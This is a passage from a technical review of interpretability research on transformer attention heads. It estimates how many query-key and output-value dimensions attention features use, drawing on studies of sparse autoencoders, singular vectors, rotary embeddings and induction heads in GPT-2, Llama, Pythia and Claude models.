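An effective rank of 2,500 is a total over millions of tokens and, like the rank of a single head, does not show how large each attention feature is. If all the directions were about equally strong, that total could come from 2,500 skip-trigrams with one dimension each or from 20 copying features with 125 dimensions each. The measurement is therefore consistent with either two classes of features or a continuum.

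Because of superposition, low rank does not imply few features either. In the SAE experiment, 32,768 features were initialized within 768 dimensions, and nearly all ended up in use.

Both measures also give less weight to rarer content. A direction that heads use once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the singular values, and it hardly affects the average loss even if it is crucial for that one prediction. The 1,600 directions that restore 99% of the loss could therefore leave out many rare features.

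### Queries, keys and values in a larger model

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, report much lower figures for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its queries and keys had a stable rank of about 0.1% of the maximum possible rank in every layer, and its values about 0.5%.

These percentages must describe all the heads in a layer together, because a stable rank is never below 1, which is already 0.8% of a single 128-dimensional head. For the values, 0.5% would be a stable rank of about 41 if the maximum is the model's d_model of 8,192, or about 5 if the maximum is 1,024, the total length of the value vectors in a layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with grouped-query attention.

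In either case, the result mainly shows that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Ramasinghe and colleagues also define stable rank without subtracting the average vector, and a large average alone can push the stable rank close to 1.

Their training experiments are better evidence that a model can work with few value dimensions. To train models over slow internet connections, they used compression that shrank the keys and values that computers exchange to less than 5% of their original size. Models with up to billions of parameters learned as well as they did without it. The subspace could rotate slightly for each chunk of text, and the models adapted to it during training, so the results do not show that ordinary models use equally few dimensions.

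### The content that sparse autoencoders find

Measuring rank does not show what the directions mean. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix. Like the value SAEs of Jermyn and colleagues, these SAEs show how much each head contributes to a feature.

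In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of a random sample of live features. Three kinds appeared in all the models they studied:

- Induction features indicate that a particular token should come next because it followed the present token earlier.
- Local context features describe the immediate surroundings, for example that the current sentence is a question.
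- High-level context features describe the topic, for example that the text is about pets.

In the SAE, induction appeared as hundreds of features, each for a particular next token. One was active when induction predicted "board" as the next token. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the induction pattern for "board" occurred but the feature was inactive, and in all of them "board" was clearly the wrong prediction. An SAE, like low-rank sparse attention, can split one general copying behaviour into many narrow features.

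They also examined the ten features most strongly associated with each of the model's 144 heads. In only 14 heads were all ten features closely related to each other, so about 90% of heads seem to have at least two unrelated roles. One head in layer 10 both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer did.

The SAEs also clarified what some induction heads move when GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that these heads signal the position of the repeated name, but had not explained how. Kissane and colleagues found features for whether that name first appeared before or after "and". When they changed the names and added text in two places but kept the name on the same side of "and", 93% of the heads' effect on the prediction remained. When they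 replaced only "and" with "alongside", 43% remained. So heads that can copy any token may move only a small amount of information on another task.

### Narrow channels between heads

An earlier study, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined how later heads pass on this signal. In the same task, "inhibition heads" produce an output that makes a later "mover head" attend less to the repeated name. To find out how much of an earlier head's output a later head reads, Merullo and colleagues started with a score from Elhage and colleagues:

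‖W_1 W_2‖_F / (‖W_1‖_F · ‖W_2‖_F).

W_1 and W_2 are the relevant circuits of the two heads, and ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify heads known to interact. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each OV circuit into its 64 rank-one pieces. In each inhibition head, one piece scored much higher than the others, and in one head its score was five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Removing this top-scoring piece usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%.

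They also replaced an inhibition head's output with points along the line this piece writes to. Moving one way along the line suppressed attention to the first name, and moving the other way suppressed attention to the second, whatever the names were. This is strong evidence that the movement has an OV dimension of 1. An earlier head that detects repeated tokens communicated with the inhibition heads through two pieces rather than one.

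One direction was not enough for more than two items. In a new task, the prompt listed several objects and then repeated all but one, and the model had to name the missing object. Changing a single inhibition head mostly moved the mover head's attention to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues could also move it to objects in the middle by changing three heads together, along one direction each. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space for up to about nine objects, but the regions began to break up with more. Setting the three outputs to the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, similar to the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The boundary heads that detect the end of a line combine in a similar way.

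Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads. This may be because a general record of the previous token needs many dimensions, but failing to find a narrow channel does not show that a wide one exists. All their examples also come from already known circuits, so they show that one-dimensional movements exist but not how common they are.

### Separate content along single directions

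A single head may move different content along different singular directions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for such cases in GPT-2 small. They split the weights of every head and MLP into singular directions and gave each direction a strength between 0 and 1. They then trained these strengths to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions on one task.

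For the task with two names, about 9% of directions remained, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. For a task in which the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, 3% remained and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. The method preserved behaviour poorly on a task about years, where 5% of directions remained and the reduced model had an exact-match score of only 0.33. These percentages combine attention and MLP weights, so they do not give the OV dimension of a behaviour.

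The pronoun task provides clearer evidence about single heads. Each singular direction of an OV circuit writes to a fixed direction in the residual stream, so researchers can compute directly from the weights which tokens it promotes. In a layer 9 head, one direction promotes "he" and "his", while another promotes "they" and "their". A layer 11 head also has separate directions for these two groups. But in a layer 10 head, two directions both promote "she" and "her". Both are more active when the subject is a woman, so it is unclear whether they belong to one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features.

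A direction with a large singular value may not be relevant. Another direction in layer 11 promotes "her" and "she" and has a singular value of 22, far above the others that Ahmad and colleagues list. But it was about equally active for men and women, and training removed it.

To test whether these directions matter, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity along them with the average for the opposite gender. This reversed nearly all of the model's pronoun choices, but only when they amplified the directions strongly, for example by a factor of 20. The directions can therefore control the prediction, but they have less influence at their normal strength.

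Singular directions are always perpendicular to each other, but features need not be. Suppose a head reads "he" and "they" from perpendicular directions and writes them equally strongly in directions 60 degrees apart. The singular directions are then the sum and the difference of the two features, and neither corresponds to a single pronoun. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to be the model's own units. Clear examples such as "he" and "they" are evidence that some singular directions are such units, but a direction nobody can interpret may be a mixture of clear features.

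### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Copying heads also differ in the kind of content they move. To distinguish token copying from concept copying, Feucht and colleagues took a head's output from a text with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a text without one. If this made the next random token more likely, the head was copying tokens. If it made the second token of a coming word more likely, such as "ax" in "w-ax-wing", the head was probably carrying the whole word. In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked high on both measures. Token-copying heads attend to the next token, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word.

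Disabling the top token-copying heads left Llama-2-7B unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate words. With 32 such heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Disabling the concept-copying heads made it worse at translation and synonyms but not at exact copying. Results for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B were similar, but those for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

The concept-copying heads seem to move a word's meaning without its language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often produced the Chinese word for "child". The two groups of heads are not strictly separate, since some heads seem to copy both tokens and concepts.

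In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) roughly estimate how many dimensions this content needs. They summed the OV circuits of the 80 heads and applied the result to word representations from Llama-2-7B. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, counting an answer as correct if the right word was the closest match. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original representations. The corresponding sum for token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

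Both sums have the full rank of 4,096, which is unsurprising because 80 heads with 128 dimensions each could supply up to 10,240. But keeping only the 256 strongest directions did not reduce accuracy. Since 256 is twice the dimension of one head, fully copying a concept may take several heads.

The figure of 256 is still a weak estimate of an OV dimension. The heads are in different layers, so the model never computes their sum in one step. The same cut also preserved accuracy for the sum of all the model's heads, which suggests that the limit depends at least partly on the test. Each analogy task used a limited list of words, and telling capital cities apart may need far fewer dimensions than copying any concept in any text.

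## How many dimensions decide where a head attends

Researchers can record what a head moves as a vector and count the directions the head uses. But the QK circuit gives each pair of tokens a single score, and researchers cannot tell from that score how many separate matches produced it. They have to break the score into parts before they can estimate an attention feature's QK dimension.

### The score as a sum of matches

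The QK circuit is a sum of at most d_head rank-one pieces. The score for the present token i and an earlier token j, before scaling, is therefore

score = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j).

The first factor is the present token's component along the query-side direction u_k, and the last factor is the earlier token's component along the key-side direction v_k. The singular value σ_k scales their product. If σ_1 = 4 and the tokens have components of 0.5 and 2 along u_1 and v_1, the first term adds 4 to the score. If σ_2 = 3 and the components along u_2 and v_2 are 0 and 5, the second term adds nothing, because the present token has no component along u_2, even though the earlier token has a large one along v_2.

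Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used this sum to count the matches behind a single score. They kept terms, starting with the largest, until the rest added up to zero or less, and treated the rest as noise. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, −1 and −2, they would keep the first two. They applied the rule to GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John, wherever a head placed more than half of its attention on one token. They usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. Which terms they kept depended on the input.

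Singular vectors come from the head's weights alone, so it is not obvious why so few of them account for a score. One explanation is that the features a head responds to lie along its singular vectors.

### Why singular vectors might match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella examined this explanation in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* by adding one attention head to the toy model of superposition. The head has to attend when one token contains a chosen feature and the other contains that feature's chosen partner. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

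Without a head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed opposite pairs. When the team added a head that had to match one feature with one partner, its QK circuit developed a single large singular value. The query-side singular vector pointed along the first feature, and the key-side one pointed along its partner. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of different importance. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values.

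Four theorems cover parts of this behaviour. The first three assume that the features are fixed and that the head responds to only one pair, x and y.

- If the features on each side span the whole space, the best QK circuit has rank 1.
- If the features are also spread equally in all directions, its singular vectors point exactly along x and y.
- If the spread is uneven by a fraction e_X on the query side and e_Y on the key side, the sine of the angle between each singular vector and its feature is less than τ / (1 − τ), where τ = 4e_X e_Y + 2e_X + 2e_Y is below 1. An unevenness of 5% on each side allows an angle of up to about 15 degrees.
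- The fourth theorem keeps the head's weights fixed after one pair has aligned. A penalty on overlap then pushes the key-side feature of a second pair to a right angle with that of the first, provided this does not make attention less accurate.

No theorem covers the case most like a language model, where there are several pairs and both features and weights change, so the evidence for that case comes from the simulations. In these, pairs aligned over a wide range of settings, but some failed to align when each feature was present less than about 4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to such pairs occurring too rarely for the model to learn them. Many features of real text are much rarer than that, although language models also train for far longer.

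The team also gave heads more pairs than dimensions, for example 10 pairs for a head of dimension 5. Each of the most important pairs kept its own singular vectors, while all the least important ones shared the last. The head cannot distinguish pairs that share a singular vector, so it can wrongly match the query side of one with the key side of another. If real heads do the same, counting singular vectors would miss many of a head's weaker matches.

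### Few matches for each pair of tokens

Nobody can observe the true features of a language model, so the team tested a prediction. If features align with singular vectors and few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. Since adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, they used relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

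In Pythia-160M, one to four singular-vector pairs were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention of 12 heads on a name-identification prompt. The number of pairs needed fell during training.

The count alone is weak evidence. If the 64 terms were random numbers averaging zero and their total were one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or five would typically be enough to reach that total. A control experiment gives better evidence. The researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the rank of the QK circuit did not change. During training, the contributions became concentrated in fewer terms with the real singular vectors but not with the rotated ones, so low rank does not explain the result. The largest terms also often came from some of the smallest singular values, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank were the cause.

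The control shows that the particular directions matter, but not that each one is a feature. Residual stream vectors tend to share some common directions, and the researchers acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with these rather than with features.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, added a causal criterion. They split a token's vector into the contributions of earlier heads and MLPs, then split each contribution along the singular vectors of the head they were studying. They removed the most influential parts one at a time until the head's attention fell below a threshold. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the resulting signals used only one singular direction. On the name task, an automated test found a meaningful description for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50%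 in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

However, whether a head attends to a token can depend on several signals in different directions. The procedure may find only some of them, because it stops once the head no longer attends strongly. A single head can also use different singular vectors for unrelated purposes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head in which setting one singular value to zero disrupted attention to an earlier "pumpkin", while other singular vectors in the same head respond to position.

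### QK diagonalization

Jermyn and colleagues tried to find a set of matches that explains a head's attention on all text. Their method, QK diagonalization, passes a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and each encoder produces a numbered list of features. Each query feature is multiplied only by the key feature with the same number. The products add up to a score, and a softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern. Training minimises the difference between this pattern and the head's real one, and penalises active features.

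The singular-vector sum already reproduces every score exactly with d_head terms, so the new description is useful only if it needs far fewer. When each feature was a single match, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 without using too many active features. However many features the team made available, only about a thousand accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and almost all of these performed induction.

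With a single head, the other features were almost never active. When the team trained on all the heads in a layer together, many were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out. The extra features made the description less sparse without making it more accurate.

Many of the induction features were easy to interpret. One performed induction on surnames, another on syllables in words that start with C or K, and another on words for directions. A head can make at most d_head independent matches, so a thousand such features in one head would have to overlap. These features could be narrow parts of a single attention feature with a high QK dimension.

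Jermyn and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that the problem is the restriction to single matches rather than poor training. They have moved on to a version in which each feature can match along several directions at once. The attention units of He and colleagues needed full-sized QK circuits, which also suggests that single matches are too restrictive.

### Do the two results conflict?

A few singular vectors are enough to reconstruct the relative attention for one pair of tokens, but rank-one features fail to reconstruct whole attention patterns. Both results can hold, partly because relative attention compares a token with the average of all the competing tokens, not with each one separately.

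If the attended token has a score of 5 and three other tokens each have a score of 0, it gets 98% of the attention. If the other three scores are instead 5, 0 and −5, their average is still 0 and the relative attention is still 5, but the attended token gets only 50%. QK diagonalization has to reproduce this difference, but the singular-vector count doesn't account for it. The terms left out of the count may also not be small. They add up to zero or less for one pair of tokens, but they may not cancel out for other pairs.

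The results also depend on the choice of examples. Most of the singular-vector results come from heads that earlier work had linked to a specific task, on prompts designed for that task. Attention in these cases is probably simpler to explain than a typical head's attention on ordinary text. QK diagonalization has to learn one set of features that works on all texts. It can use different features from that set on different texts, though, so the variety of texts alone does not explain its failure.

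*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) suggests how large this difference could be. It covers 5,888 key-value heads in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In every head, 2 to 11 components captured 90% of the variance in the scores on real text. The effective rank of the QK weights was 5 to 25 times that of the scores. A projection that compresses the keys well has to change with the context.

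When researchers pool many texts, the number of dimensions is much higher. According to *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026), the queries and keys of Qwen3-0.6B typically need 50 to 60 of their 128 dimensions to reach the same 90% threshold. This figure describes the vectors rather than the scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are consistent with a head using few dimensions on any one text and different ones on other texts.

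This does not guarantee that a sparse set of fixed features exists. The 2 to 11 components are the best possible ones for a particular text, and a dictionary that must work for all texts may need more active features for the same accuracy. Counts from a single pair of tokens are also only lower estimates of a feature's QK dimension.

### Letting features combine freely

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 project on GPT-2 small, allowed each query feature to pair with more than one key feature. It trained two sparse dictionaries per layer, one for the queries of all 12 heads and one for their keys. It trained them to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the queries and keys themselves, because most differences between low scores have almost no effect after the softmax. A second training step then identified which combinations of query feature,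 key feature and head could be removed without changing the pattern.

With 14 to 20 active features on each side, the reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance. The second step removed more than 99.9% of about 69 million possible combinations, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. The 99.9% figure overstates the sparsity because most of the removed combinations involved features that were never active. Among combinations of live features, the step removed 80% to 90%.

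| Live features (layers numbered from 0) | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key side | 524 | 256 | 466 |
| Query side | 144 | 157 | 270 |

Each dictionary had room for 2,400 features. The researchers suspect that the way they trained the dictionaries partly explains why many features were dead, but the number of live features was stable across settings. Every layer had fewer query features than key features. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar imbalance in one layer of a different model, with 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. These feature counts don't measure dimension, because several features can share the same few directions.

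Many features were active much more often than features in a typical SAE. One common query feature makes several heads attend to the first token, apparently to switch them off when there is no useful information to move. A complete description of attention patterns therefore has to cover both specific matches and this default behaviour, which studies of chosen token pairs often leave out.

The project reproduced attention patterns with far fewer active features than a layer has query and key dimensions, while QK diagonalization did not. Free combination may be one reason, but the two projects also used different models and measures of error, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

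### Attributing a score to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues avoid training new features for queries and keys. In July 2025, they introduced QK attribution, which uses SAEs trained on the residual stream. An SAE describes each token's vector as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. If feature m has strength a_m and direction d_m at the present token, and feature n has strength a_n and direction d_n at the earlier one, the pair contributes

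a_m a_n (d_mᵀ W_QK d_n)

to the score. Together with the terms that involve the bias or the error, these contributions add up exactly to the score. Researchers can then sort them by size and read off which properties of the two tokens matter most.

The pattern of strong and weak feature pairs is more informative about a head's QK dimension than the number of pairs, since many pairs can be part of one match. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for "the token after Mary". Separately, features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the two tokens interacted with each other. Interactions between the two groups, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

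If one query direction read both properties and one key direction read both of their partners, all four combinations would be strong. Making only the two matching combinations strong requires a QK dimension of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other interactions also contributed. One came from the query-side bias, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to names.

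The method explains attention scores, not attention weights. A head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the scores of other tokens, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The error terms can also hide part of the explanation.

### Measuring the rank of a chosen match

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* gives the most direct estimates of QK dimension. A researcher picks a property they think a head matches on, then averages the product q kᵀ separately over query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that don't, holding other properties constant. The difference between the two averages is a d_head by d_head matrix. The estimated rank of the match is the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

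The researchers tested this on small heads trained to find an item by matching two hidden variables of known dimension. The method recovered the right ranks as long as the two dimensions added up to less than d_head. Above that limit, the head stored the variables in superposition and the estimates became unreliable. Below it, the head treated each coordinate of a variable as a separate match, so a rank of 3 can mean that the researcher asked about three one-dimensional matches at once.

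The team then studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Some heads select list items that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories gave a rank of 1, but the design makes this almost inevitable because all the queries for one category encode the same request. If queries and keys otherwise vary independently, the difference is the average query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 whatever the head does.

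Exchanging the five-dimensional category component between two tokens moved attention from one to the other, and did so much more than exchanging a random five-dimensional component. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads also use other dimensions.

A second task gave more varied results. The prompt describes several objects in labelled boxes and ends with a question such as "Which box contains the jam?" A head can find the answer by order (the jam was the second object) or by identity (the object was jam).

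- Matching by order usually had a rank of 2 or 3.
- Matching by identity usually had a rank of 9 or 10.

Here the queries vary along with the matches, so the design does not force a rank of 1. The ranks also levelled off as the researchers added more objects. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random components of the same ranks had almost no effect.

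These are good examples of intermediate QK dimensions, well above 1 but far below the heads' 128. They are evidence against the idea that QK dimensions are always either 1 or close to the head's maximum. However, they come from a few heads on an artificial task and depend on what the researchers chose to compare, so they do not show how common each size is.

### How rotary embeddings change the QK circuit

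Rotary embeddings turn each pair of query and key dimensions by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. *LeRoPE* (2026) gives the usual speeds as

θ_m = 10,000^(−2m / d_head), for m from 0 to d_head/2 − 1.

In a 128-dimensional head, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, a pair in the middle in about 630, and the slowest in about 54,000. If the two tokens are r positions apart, each pair contributes

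a_m cos(θ_m r) + b_m sin(θ_m r)

to the score, where a_m and b_m depend on the content of the tokens.

The head therefore has a different QK circuit, W_Qᵀ R_r W_K, for each distance r, where R_r contains the rotations. Each circuit has rank at most d_head, but the singular vectors can differ between circuits. Franco and colleagues avoid this by applying an equivalent adjustment to the token vectors, so that one matrix gives the correct scores at all distances. But the same content then has different adjusted vectors at different positions, which could spread one feature over several singular vectors.

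### Dimensions that contribute little at long range

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that heads cannot make good use of the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions for long-distance retrieval. The distance to the relevant token varies so much that these pairs could be at any angle when the head compares the query with the key. A match that raises the score at one distance lowers it a few tokens further away, so it cannot reliably help the head find the token.

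In the first experiment, a small attention model was trained to retrieve values by their keys. With rotary embeddings, the model gave little weight to the fast-rotating dimensions, and removing them hardly affected its performance. Removing the slow-rotating ones did much more harm. This difference disappeared without rotary embeddings.

They then tested three language models with 128-dimensional heads. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers removed dimensions only in heads that attended strongly to the documents. The table gives the average accuracy in percent with the answer in the first, tenth or last document.

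| Model | All dimensions | Fastest 32 removed | Slowest 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

A quarter of the query and key dimensions in these heads therefore contributed very little to this task. Removing only the slowest 16 did little or no harm in Llama and OLMo when the answer was in the last document, which is expected if slow pairs matter most at long range. In Qwen, removing them did as much harm when the answer was in the last document as when it was elsewhere.

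Later papers broadly support this account. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses only the slow dimensions of retrieval heads to choose which distant tokens to attend to. *LeRoPE* reports better language modelling when models learn the speeds instead of using the fixed series. In a simplified retrieval task in *AdaRoPE* (2026), a head with fixed speeds relied mainly on one pair, while a head with learned speeds used all its pairs and was more accurate. Some capacity therefore goes unused because of the position encoding rather than a lack of things to match.

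*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) shows that training data also influence which pairs a model uses. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all speeds contributed about equally before training, but slow ones contributed most afterwards. The distribution was similar for general instructions and for mathematics problems. The paper's theory is that the most useful speed is the fastest one at which a pair makes no more than half a turn over the range of relevant distances, or π/W for a range of W tokens. In a small attention-only model trained on artificial sequences, the average speed in use followed this rule closely, at about 3.02/W.

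Slow pairs encode position too, only more coarsely than fast ones, and Wu and colleagues also reject a simple division in which fast pairs carry position and slow pairs carry meaning. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) finds that heads can perform well on tasks based on meaning if they have access to slow pairs, but this finding concerns which pairs are useful for a task, not what the pairs contain.

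Fast pairs remain useful for attending to nearby positions. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that in Llama's previous-token heads, the rotary dimensions that distinguish earlier from later positions are concentrated among the fast pairs. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads that attend to a token at a fixed distance, whatever the text. Their queries all point in nearly the same direction, and so do their keys, although the weight matrices have a much higher effective rank. Removing the fast pairs weakened this fixed-distance attention.

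Content has almost no effect on which token such a head attends to. Like the previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, this match has a QK dimension of about 1 but can still occupy many of the head's dimensions. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) links QK weights spread over many directions to heads that mainly attend to the first and most recent tokens, and weights concentrated in a few directions to heads that search the whole text.

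## Whether the source of information and its content form one unit

An attention feature combines a condition on two tokens with the content that moves between them. Most estimates measure the dimensions of the condition (QK) and the content (OV) separately. These measurements describe a single feature only if the condition and content also form one unit in the model.

Suppose a layer attends to previous tokens and also to the last newline. It moves content directions 1, 2 and 3 from previous tokens, and directions 3 and 4 from the last newline. The number and size of the layer's features depend on what researchers count as one unit.

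| Unit | Features | OV dimension of each |
|---|---|---|
| A condition with everything it moves | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| A direction of content with all its conditions | 4 | 1 |
| A pair of one condition and one direction | 5 | 1 |

The first description would be a natural choice if each condition had its own content, because no direction would belong to two features, but the choice would be arbitrary if any content could move under any condition. Jermyn and colleagues call condition and content "coupled" if models learn them together.

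A head's architecture automatically couples the source of information and its content to some extent. The head computes a token's key and value from the same vector, so when it attends to newlines, it also receives whatever content newlines have. It also has only one OV circuit, which transforms the attended token in the same way regardless of why the head attended to it. It is an open question how far models go beyond this and learn to pair particular content with particular conditions for attention.

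### Transcoder features against autoencoder features

To test whether condition and content are coupled, Jermyn and colleagues compared MTC features with SAE features. An MTC learns what a feature moves and which heads move it at the same time, whereas an SAE learns its features without information about where heads will move them. If condition and content are coupled, MTC features should describe attention better.

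In the first comparison, the team inspected both kinds of feature on the same texts, moving each SAE feature through the single head that moved it most in each text. Allowing only one head favours the MTC, but choosing it separately for each text favours the SAE, because an MTC feature has fixed head loadings. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner, which the team called a "weak update" towards coupling. They had not yet tried moving the SAE features through all the heads.

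For the second comparison, they trained a model with one encoder and two decoders. One decoder worked as in an SAE, and the other as in an MTC that restricts each feature to one head. Only the SAE part of the training could change the encoder. They compared this model with an ordinary single-head MTC, whose encoder learns directly from the attention task.

The jointly trained model had a somewhat lower error only when very few features were active and errors were high. Otherwise, its error was about the same or substantially higher. Its features were also much harder to interpret, since many attended very broadly or combined unrelated meanings. From both comparisons, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that condition and content are "likely coupled" and recommended methods for studying them jointly.

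An MTC could also perform better even if source and content were not coupled. Suppose a token has 50 active SAE features, but the layer reads only ten of them and moves those ten wherever its heads attend. The layer then moves the same content in every condition. The jointly trained model still has 50 active features, while an MTC can leave out the 40 that never move. A more specific control would first train an encoder on the attention task with the same mixture of heads for every feature, then freeze the encoder and let each feature learn its own mixture.

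The result at low L0 also suggests that training affected the comparison. The ordinary single-head MTC could have learned the same weights as the jointly trained model, so its higher error there must come from imperfect training or from a sparsity penalty that only approximates L0.

Some MTC features with similar head loadings form clusters with related content. This is a little more evidence that source and content are coupled, because if content were independent of head loadings, the clusters would contain random mixtures of content. But the team described only a few of the clusters.

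### Matching by rhyme and copying as usual

In induction, condition and content are independent in that any match can occur with any content. They are still coupled, because the head always combines the same general rule for matching with the same general rule for copying, so it is reasonable to treat induction as one unit. In July 2025, Anthropic described the copying rule in terms of features, with the OV circuit turning a feature for any property X of the attended token into say(X), a feature that makes the model produce X next.

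Later heads combine the copying rule with other matching rules. Luger and colleagues used their tool HeadVis to examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text, and found one that performs induction on rhymes. In one text, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Splitting the attention score into pairs of features showed a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The largest term on the OV side turned "the current token is a newline" into "say a newline", as in literal induction.

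This head's unusual behaviour therefore comes entirely from its QK circuit. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match opposites, words across languages, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. If content alone defined a feature, all these heads would implement the same feature.

A copying rule does not guarantee a large OV dimension in practice. Rhymes usually come at the ends of lines, so the rhyme head may mostly copy newlines and a few other tokens. Luger and colleagues did not measure how varied the copied content is.

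### Three behaviours in one head

The early head that attends between newlines, within long words and within years such as 1776 looks more like a collection of skip-trigrams. Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where its output was largest. They found separate clusters for its three behaviours.

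The keys and outputs both come from the attended token, and a newline differs from a "1" in many ways, so their clusters are not independent evidence. The OV circuit could have discarded those differences, but it preserves them. The queries, which come from the present token, also form separate clusters. Each condition in this head therefore has its own content, and the head contains at least three features.

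Luger and colleagues are fairly confident in this interpretation but treat the clusters as a way to generate hypotheses, since directions with high variance may not affect attention. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce the original head's output.

Even for years, the condition for the head's behaviour is hard to state. The feature pairs suggest that the head matches "1" with any three-digit ending, which would cover 1000 to 1999. But in tests with different years in the same text, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Describing the behaviour as one query-key match may therefore leave out part of the condition.

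Heads with several functions are probably common. Kissane and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small have more than one function. Ahmad and colleagues describe a head in the same model whose singular directions have different functions, with one direction separating entities from actions. A study that treats each head as one feature would therefore count too few features and overestimate how many dimensions each one has.

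### One rule for many kinds of answer

A head can also seem to have several behaviours when it may have only one. Kamath and colleagues first studied the answer-selection head on multiple-choice questions, such as one about the year World War II ended. On these questions, a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matches a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the answer's label.

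Luger and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary text, in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. The key features mark some content as relevant, the query features indicate that the model is about to produce content with that mark, and the OV circuit copies it. The head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, with no separate clusters.

However, each kind of text activates different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have either one general rule or many specific rules of the same form.

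To distinguish these possibilities, the team multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest features marked other kinds of relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. In the head with three behaviours, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

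Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

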